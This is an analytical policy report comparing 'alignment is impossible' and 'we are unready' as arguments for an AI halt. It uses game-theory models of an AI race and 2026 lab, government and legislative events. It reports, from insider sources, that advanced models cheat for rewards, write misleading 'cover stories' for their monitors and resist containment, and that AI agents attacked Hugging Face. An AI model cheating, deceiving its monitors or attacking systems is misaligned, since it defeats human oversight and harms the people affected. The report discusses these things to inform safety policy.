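No study found for this report compares "superintelligence can never be controlled" with "nobody yet knows how to control it". Bryson Gillette used the closest wording, "becoming impossible to control", but did not test a milder version alongside it. Toscano and Stone tested anonymous quotations from five public figures, but none was about whether people could control AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) examines changes in question wording, but only to see whether they alter voters' preferences between policies.

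Without data, a simple calculation can at least show what the answer depends on. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that support for a halt rises by 12 percentage points among people who accept the impossibility claim, and by 10 points among people who accept the unreadiness claim. People who reject the claim they hear don't change their minds. The overall gain is the share who accept the claim multiplied by the rise among them. The stronger claim therefore does at least as well only if

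12 × (share accepting the stronger claim) ≥ 10 × (share accepting the weaker claim),

which means that at least five-sixths as many people must accept it. If 60% accept the weaker claim, total support rises by 6 points, and the stronger claim needs 50% to match that.

Less friendly assumptions raise the bar:

| What happens with the stronger claim (invented numbers) | Share who must accept it |
|---|---|
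| People who reject it don't move | 50% |
| Support for a halt falls by 3 points among people who reject it | 60% |
| A rebuttal wipes out the gain among a third of those who accept it | 75% |

The stronger claim implies the weaker one, so if people are consistent, no more than 60% can believe it here. At best, it could match the weaker claim in the second row, and it would do worse in the third. But a rebuttal could also damage the weaker claim, and then the share of believers the stronger claim needs to match it would fall again.

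The stronger claim can also do better than the first row suggests, because a listener who doesn't believe alignment is impossible might still conclude that it hasn't been solved yet. Suppose 40% of people accept the stronger claim and move by 12 points, and another 20% reject it but accept the weaker one and move by 10. The total gain is then 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 points, more than the weaker claim achieved alone.

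So the result depends less on the difference between 12 and 10 than on how people respond when they find a claim exaggerated. No message test has measured whether they accept a milder version of the claim, ignore the speaker or turn against the cause.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure the effect of claiming that alignment is impossible fairly easily by randomly assigning adults to three groups. Two groups would each read a short speech from the same speaker, calling for the same halt. One speech would say that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, and the other that nobody yet knows how. The speeches would otherwise be identical, including an account of the Hugging Face break-in. The third group would read something unrelated.

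Everyone would then answer questions about three things:

- whether they support a halt, with separate questions about a permanent ban and a ban that ends when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe
- how far they trust the speaker
- whether governments should spend more on safety research.

Next, all three groups would read the same rebuttal, perhaps from a well-known researcher who says that engineers have proved some AI systems safe and that methods are improving. They would answer the questions again immediately and a month later, because a campaign needs support that lasts. It would also help to ask people who rejected the stronger claim whether they accept the weaker one.

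The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 60% of one group supports a halt and 65% of the other does. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its "power") and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, the number in each group is roughly

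7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With 0.60 and 0.65, this comes to about 1,470 people per group, or about 4,400 for all three. If 30% of them don't come back after a month, the researchers should start with 2,100 per group.

Most existing tests are much too small to compare the two claims. Johanna had about 300 people per group, enough to detect a gap of about 11 points on a question like this one but not a gap of five. The real gap may be smaller still. If the two speeches produced 60% and 62% support, a test would need about 9,300 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an older test of four essays about AI risk. Together, the essays did better than a control essay, but the differences between them were not statistically significant.

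A difference that small would hardly matter to a campaign, which could then choose between the claims on other grounds, such as which one is true. Trust after the rebuttal might matter more. If Tenney and colleagues' finding carries over, people would trust the speaker who said "never" more than the other speaker before the rebuttal, but less after it. The experiment would also have to be repeated with legislators' staff, who hear more rebuttals than voters do, though recruiting 1,470 of them for each group would be hard.

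## A game-theory case for a moratorium, and what certainty would add

Even a government whose voters want a halt has to worry about rivals that keep developing AI. Opponents say that stopping would hand the lead to China. The impossibility claim provides a strong answer. If nobody can control a superintelligence, no country can win the race to build one, because even the first to finish would have a machine that won't obey it.

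The unreadiness claim looks weaker here, because a government told that nobody *yet* knows how to control a superintelligence may hope that its own engineers will work it out in time or get lucky. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that hope is enough to keep a race going.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with made-up scores for two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better whether the other country holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0),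 so both race and end up with 2.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful" because both governments would fear that falling a few months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the passage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores are wrong. They lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get to dominate its rivals, who could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

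That is only narrowly true. With the new scores, racing and holding back both score 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. A government that isn't sure what its rival will do would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, which is plausible. But they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, and the impossibility claim might help most in that case.

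### A model with a price on disaster

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct game-theory case for a halt. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. In the paper's model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a prize worth 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss C, which can be larger than the prize.

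Three other numbers matter:

- s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, since surveys of AI researchers suggest a risk of around 15%.
- W is how much better it is to win than to lose safely. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- σ is the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

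Pausing makes a system safer but slows the state down. The advantage of racing depends on B = (1 − s) ÷ σ, which is 1.5 when s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1. If the states are equally capable, each has an even chance of winning when both race or both pause, but a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time.

The appendix gives formulas for the cost at which a state switches from racing to pausing. For equally capable states, they are:

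Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ ½ × W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) − 1

Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ ½ × sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) − 1

With s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If both states pause, each has an even chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races instead has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C passes about 1.6, the first threshold.

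Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds":

| World | What the states do | Cost C, for equally capable states |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Doesn't occur |

Subversion can happen only if there is a gap between the leader and the laggard. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

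The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that racing will bring victory. If W falls to 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

Most people would say that human extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning a race is good. If governments share that view, two equal rivals are at least in the Trust world, where both can stop as long as each believes the other will. This result requires only a 15% risk of losing control, a much weaker claim than that control is impossible.

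### What "pause" means in the model

In this model, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence, more slowly but always safely. When both states pause, one of them still wins the prize, and a state that pauses alone still has about an 18% chance of winning. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is impossible has to reject the assumption that a pausing state can reach it, and so can't simply rely on the model's result.

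The threshold for stopping is higher if a pause really stops all work and the status quo is worth 0, the same as losing safely. Neither state then gets the prize if both stop, while a state that builds alone can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. So a state stops alongside its rival only if C is above about 5.7, rather than 1.6. Extinction is probably still bad enough to pass that threshold.

The other threshold disappears. If the rival is going to build anyway, a state can expect −0.15C if it stops and 0.425 − 0.15C if it races. Racing is better by 0.425 however terrible the disaster is, because the state faces the same expected harm from it either way.

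*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a cancellation effect. If both players would suffer the same catastrophe, its size doesn't affect when they choose to deploy. They act on the fear of coming second instead, because even a slim chance of controlling the system is better than the follower's chance, which is zero. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter a race that has already begun, and that smaller disasters won't serve as effective warnings either.

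The same thing happens in a model from the research organisation RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries develop AGI either carefully or fast. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either goes fast, both pay a cost c. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a fast one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

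(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

For example, if x is 0.2 and A is 10 more than B, the left side is 3. Both countries go fast when c is below 3, but when c is above 3, both can go carefully if each trusts the other. A country that expects its rival to go fast, however, gains 3 by going fast too, whatever c is, because it suffers c either way.

This shows how the impossibility claim differs from a claim that AI is extremely dangerous. A greater danger raises c, which doesn't help against a rival that has already decided to race. But if nobody can control the system, the first country to build it gains nothing over the other, so A equals B and there is no reason to race even if the rival carries on.

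### A simpler game

The following game, devised for this report, separates the two claims more clearly. It resembles the one in the LessWrong post, and its numbers are invented. Let q be the chance that whoever builds the first superintelligence keeps control of it. For each country, today's position is worth 0, building first and keeping control is worth +1, the other country doing so is worth −1, and loss of control by either is worth −10. If both try to build it, each has an even chance of finishing first.

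The table shows what one country can expect:

| Chance of keeping control (q) | Neither builds | It builds alone | Both build | Rival builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | +0.45 | −0.5 | −1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −5 | −5.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −9.45 | −9.5 | −9.55 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Suppose first that the rival has halted and inspectors can verify it. Building alone is then worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10, which is positive only if q is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A government should therefore halt unless it is at least 91% sure of keeping control. The unreadiness claim is enough to justify halting in this case, since a government that doesn't know how to control a system can hardly be 91% sure of controlling it.

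The LessWrong post reaches a similar figure. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of it is enough to make a mutual halt stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect either figure, because neither side can lose to a rival that has stopped.

If the rival will build regardless, and a second competitor doesn't change q, then halting is worth 9q − 10 and joining the race is worth 10q − 10, so joining is better by q. Even when disaster is 95% likely, a country gains 0.05 by joining, and the incentive disappears only when q = 0.

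A reader of the post proposed a game in which everyone loses no matter who builds AI, and named it after Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The post's author replied that, under the post's assumptions, the game has this outcome only on the "knife edge" where disaster is certain.

In practice, a government doesn't need to be quite so certain, because racing costs money. If that cost is worth more than q to the government, it should stay out. If the chance of keeping control is 0.5%, joining gains only 0.005 of the value of winning safely. The near-certainty in MIRI's book would therefore give a government almost as strong a reason to stay out as the impossibility claim would, without ruling out alignment forever.

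The impossibility claim does have another advantage. If nobody can align AI, a government can't justify racing on the grounds that its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. The unreadiness claim leaves room for that argument. Suppose a government gives itself a 60% chance of keeping control and its rival 40%. Joining the race is then better by 1.5, three times the gain when both have a 50% chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people have treated the risk of misalignment as an argument for racing.

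### When a second racer makes things worse

Joining the race probably lowers the chance of keeping control, though the argument so far has assumed that chance stays the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Racing also moves staff and computers from safety research to making systems more capable.

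In the simple game, halting becomes the better choice if joining lowers q by more than a tenth of its value. If the rival has a 50% chance of keeping control when it builds alone, halting is worth −5.5. Joining is also worth −5.5 if competition cuts that chance to 45%, and −6 if competition cuts it to 40%. For a catastrophe 100 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a hundredth instead of a tenth. The size of the catastrophe cancels out only when the country's choice doesn't affect its likelihood.

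The calculations above assume that only the first superintelligence matters, but a second might also be able to kill everyone. If each country has a chance q of controlling its own system and their failures are independent, the chance that both keep control is q². Halting is then better whenever q is below 0.9, even if the rival carries on. The case for halting is weaker if both countries use similar methods, because their systems would tend to fail together.

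How much real competition lowers q is uncertain. If the rival is already going as fast as it can, another racer may change little. If the rival is ahead and could otherwise slow down, a new racer might make it cut corners. But this argument for halting requires only that control is difficult and that haste makes it harder. It doesn't work if alignment is impossible, because q is then already zero and racing can't lower it.

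The argument fails if a government thinks that domination by its rival would be as bad as extinction. A safe loss is then also worth −10, so halting while the rival builds is worth −10 whatever the value of q. Joining the race always offers some chance of a better outcome, however small competition makes that chance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States regards a Chinese victory as no better than loss of control, it will build, despite the risk to humanity.

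This is the hardest kind of government to persuade, and the impossibility claim suits it best. If alignment is impossible, neither the government nor the rival it fears can win the race.

### How much trust a halt needs

Few governments are sure that a rival will halt or sure that it won't. Let t be the chance that the rival halts. In the simple game, with q unaffected by competition, halting is better if

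t > q ÷ [10 × (1 − q)].

At q = 0.9, a government needs to be 90% sure that its rival will comply. At q = 0.5 it needs to be only 10% sure, and at q = 0.1 about 1%. Convincing governments that control is doubtful therefore provides most of the benefit, and convincing them that it is impossible adds little. A government that fears domination as much as extinction must be surer of its rival's compliance, about 38% at q = 0.5.

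Katzke and Futerman make the same point without these numbers. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which both countries prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other to. Inspections can therefore be far from perfect, as long as they make cheating unlikely enough. Katzke and Futerman think today's methods would need enormous data centres, which other countries could see. They also think whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could help. They acknowledge that hiding a project would become easier if developers could split training between many sites or do it with much less computing power.

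They take no position on how likely a country is to lose control. Two of the dangers they describe would remain even if control were perfect. A rival might attack before the first country finished building a superintelligence, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy. A government that accepts this has reasons to halt that don't depend on either claim about alignment.

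Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which two countries earn ordinary profits from AI until one develops AGI. Each can punish the other for cheating by going fast in every later round. This threat keeps both careful if AGI probably won't arrive soon and mutual caution earns them more in the meantime than mutual haste. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds are left for punishment, so governments would do better to agree early. They must also be able to detect cheating to punish it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) similarly finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

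The impossibility claim adds most to the case for a moratorium when no such inspection is possible. A government that believes alignment is impossible doesn't need to trust anyone, since it has no reason to build even if its rival does.

Tan suggests that sharing the benefits would also remove the incentive. If both countries would benefit equally from a controlled superintelligence, neither gains anything by finishing first, whatever the value of q. But the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promise to share when nobody could force it to.

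### What the rival government believes

A claim about control affects a race only if the other side believes it. Suppose the impossibility claim convinces the United States, but China thinks its risk of losing control is only 5%. If the United States halts, China's expected payoff from building alone is +0.45, so it builds. A mutual halt would only require China to put that risk above 9%, which is much easier to accept than the claim that control is impossible.

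Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, a declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit, and the new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and none of it measures how China's leaders weigh losing control of AI against losing to the United States.

In public, the U.S. and Chinese governments both talk as if AI can be controlled. In July, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for AI to advance "with both speed and stability" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

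US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should decide on major military uses of AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

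We can't tell from these statements what either government privately thinks. But a diplomat who argued that control is impossible would be telling both governments that their stated policy cannot work. If the diplomat argued instead that nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence, they could ask both governments to apply that policy and wait until somebody has.

The two governments have also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. If American officials used it to report something like the Hugging Face break-in, China would have evidence from a rival with strong reasons to hide it. Such a report might lower China's estimate of q more than an impossibility proof from an American university, which Chinese officials could dismiss as an attempt to slow them down.

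## Warnings from inside the laboratories in 2026

Employees of AI companies have reasons to keep bad news quiet, so their warnings are hard to dismiss. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The warnings became much blunter that autumn. The best-known made the unreadiness claim, and companies and governments responded within weeks.

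### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

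The post had over 115 million views by the next day. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his shares. His warning is hard to dismiss as advertising, because he no longer gains anything when Anthropic's technology sounds powerful.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In the reply, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

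Hubinger is making claim (d), with some of claim (c), and his job is to solve the problem. His estimate is also much easier to defend than Stop AI's 99%. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an average of about 16%, so an opponent can't call him a crank without saying the same of much of the field. Scher and colleagues had already argued that a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt.

Neither man needed to say that alignment is impossible. But Coxon didn't say what governments should do, and another article in Fortune (2026) criticized him for that. He asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and suggested that they call for different conditions. A listener could conclude either that governments should ban superintelligence or that Anthropic should hire more safety researchers.

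### Too unsafe to release

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, but others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

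The warnings included two technical reasons for concern. First, more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training. Second, companies have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models now show less of this reasoning, and some write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them.

Mills's sources also said that in internal tests the models had become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control. Those words describe particular models and the companies' current methods, though a campaigner could quote them in support of claim (a). The employees who wanted training to stop doubted whether anyone could fix the problem, and that doubt is a good enough reason to stop without being sure that nobody can.

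A warning about release has a weakness, because a company can respond by keeping the model to itself. Employees were already debating whether to reserve the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released either. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but neither company promised to stop training.

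### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The decision came before Mills's article, which mentions it, so the article can't have caused the delay.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had already given two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of badly aligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

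In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained the next generation. The company would use the six-week delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

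The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time this and Amodei's other proposals would gain. One of the others is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try 14 days, and Amodei suggested a law might start with 60 to 90 days. The table gives the median estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

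| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Same | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Same | Automation of nearly all office work | About 3.5–5 months |

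So a delay of 42 days gains two or three days, presumably in part because other research continues and the next model starts late but with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all these forecasts are very uncertain. Amodei could fairly reply that the aim was better security, and that security improvements made during those six weeks are useful however little the delay slows AI down, but the same essay presents the delay as a step towards pacing the frontier.

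In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. Six weeks is about 12% of one year. He wants governments and other companies to coordinate to provide the rest of that time, and says that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

The main practical weakness of the unreadiness claim is that a company can agree with it, announce a delay and say it will be ready soon. Critics then have to argue about whether six weeks is enough, a much less dramatic subject than human extinction. A company can't answer the impossibility claim this way, because if alignment is impossible, no delay would help.

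Campaigners can fix much of the weakness by demanding a halt that depends on evidence instead of one that lasts a fixed time. Anthropic has already partly accepted this. It will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). That makes the delay a very small conditional halt, but Anthropic wants to train the model and also decides whether it has met the condition.

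Outsiders have reasons to distrust that judge. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a trick. Earlier in the autumn, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic shares to the public. Karpf also objected that outside monitors have little power unless a government can punish the company they monitor.

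### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei rejects a full pause. He argues that it isn't feasible, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The claim that alignment is impossible has a use that the claim that we are unready doesn't, because anyone who could prove it would have a leading company's written promise to act on it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios, from very easy to impossible. In the worst, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic says its role would then be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm.

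Nobody can prove that alignment is impossible, and Anthropic's text suggests that it would be hard to show by experiment. The company warns that the worst scenario may look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. It also expects the failure of its own safety methods to be the main sign that the problem can't be solved. On that approach, conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use.

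The same document is more useful to campaigners where it discusses a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which it suggests putting the effort into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". It also says that Anthropic should always assume it may be in one of these bad scenarios until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. This doesn't commit the company to halting now, because it only has to assume that it may be in such a scenario. But Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan and isn't clearly on track sounds a lot like the near-pessimistic case. A campaigner could reasonably ask Anthropic what evidence shows otherwise without having to prove that alignment is impossible.

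Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement, and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to allow time for a deal. Both reject Amodei's reassurance, but neither claims that the risks can never be made very small.

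Amodei's defenders say Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and 60% if a rival does. If there is one rival and each is equally likely to finish first, the chance of a good outcome is 70% when both race and 60% when Anthropic drops out.

Dropping out might also persuade others to stop. If it has a chance r of bringing about a general halt, and we count a halt as a good outcome, the overall chance becomes

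r + 0.6 × (1 − r).

This is at least 70% when r is 25% or more. Whether a company should stop alone therefore depends on how many others would follow.

The impossibility claim makes this calculation trivial, because if neither company can build safe AI, any chance of a general halt is worth taking. But the result is the same if Anthropic is merely no more likely than its rival to build safe AI, for instance if each has a 60% chance of doing so. Campaigners can therefore challenge Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than everyone else, which is much easier than arguing that alignment is impossible.

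The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks companies should stop without waiting for the others. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Even if six more generations of AI come before people lose control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the waits gain only 84 days. This argument doesn't require believing that alignment is impossible, since not knowing where the edge is should be enough to make the driver stop.

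### The proposals before Congress

Support for slowing down spread among company leaders. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed Amodei's September essay, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. The White House pushed back but later issued an accord recommending that outside evaluators be placed inside AI companies.

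By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under all of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, while states could keep stricter laws of their own. They differ in how much they demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
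- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast AI becomes more capable. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

None of these proposals is a halt, and none has become law. All three depend on a regulator being able to tell a dangerous model from an acceptable one, so they fit badly with the claim that every superintelligence must be dangerous and much better with the unreadiness claim. Schiff's proposal even puts some of the burden on the developer. But approval before release wouldn't by itself prevent an accident with an unreleased model, which is the danger Mills's sources described.

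Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Amodei is right that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, those measures would come too late to prevent it, even if the act passed immediately. The unreadiness claim has persuaded some legislators to write laws, but not to treat the danger as close.

### Burnham's line in the sand

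On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he had intervened partly because of conversations with AI companies, where even the people building the technology were becoming worried. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier.

Burnham wants nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself "in ways that we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control". Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts check developers' work, and that AI serves good purposes.

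Andy Burnham based his warning that AI could outpace human control on a letter from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcribes Burnham reading from it. The institute is "highly uncertain", but thinks that if nothing changes, AI's capabilities may outrun "the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

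None of this wording relies on a claim of impossibility. "Guarantee" comes close to claim (b), but Burnham is describing what people might be unable to do at the tipping point. The institute's remark about proof is claim (d). The compact's first requirement, that people can step in, assumes that control is possible. Burnham told the committee that AI could bring huge benefits and that he didn't want to create a sense that "all is doom".

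His argument, like Amodei's, is mostly about speed. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, also spoke of "AI systems that are advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe". If control is falling behind, the natural remedy is to slow AI down until control catches up. Arguing from speed alone doesn't commit anyone to a ban, which is a much larger step.

Burnham's principle could still support a halt. If humans must always keep control, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, then nobody should build one until someone learns how. If control is impossible, the same principle would support a permanent ban. Burnham drew neither conclusion, and his government still opposes Sobel's bill. But campaigners can now ask him what should happen to a company that can't show it will keep control, and he can answer without taking a position on whether control is possible.

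The answer would also depend on what the companies disclose, because a regulator that sees only what a company chooses to show can't judge whether the company is ready. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe.

### Giving up on a full explanation

On 3 December Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, announced that it would put less effort into explaining networks completely and more into safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete explanation had proved difficult, while work on tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary text was progressing better. Anthropic was already building monitors on these tools, though they weren't yet reliable enough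 to be the main line of defence.

Coxon had asked for a rigorous understanding of a superintelligence's mind, but one of the best-equipped teams in the world has stopped making that its main goal, even for much weaker systems. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible can treat this as an admission that such an understanding can't be achieved. Yampolskiy has long argued that people can't fully understand advanced AI.

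But a team that wants results in 18 months would drop a project that needed 20 years as readily as one that could never succeed, so we can't tell from the announcement which kind this was. Control may not require a complete explanation anyway.

Someone who makes the unreadiness claim can cite the announcement as evidence both that the tools are improving, so time might help, and that they aren't yet good enough to rely on. The tools might also address one of the problems Mills reported, because a monitor that reads a model's internal activity may detect when the model's written reasoning hides its real reasoning. But a company can cite the same progress to argue that a fix is coming and nobody needs to halt. Campaigners could respond by asking how often the monitors miss deception that researchers have planted, and how low that figure must be before training continues.
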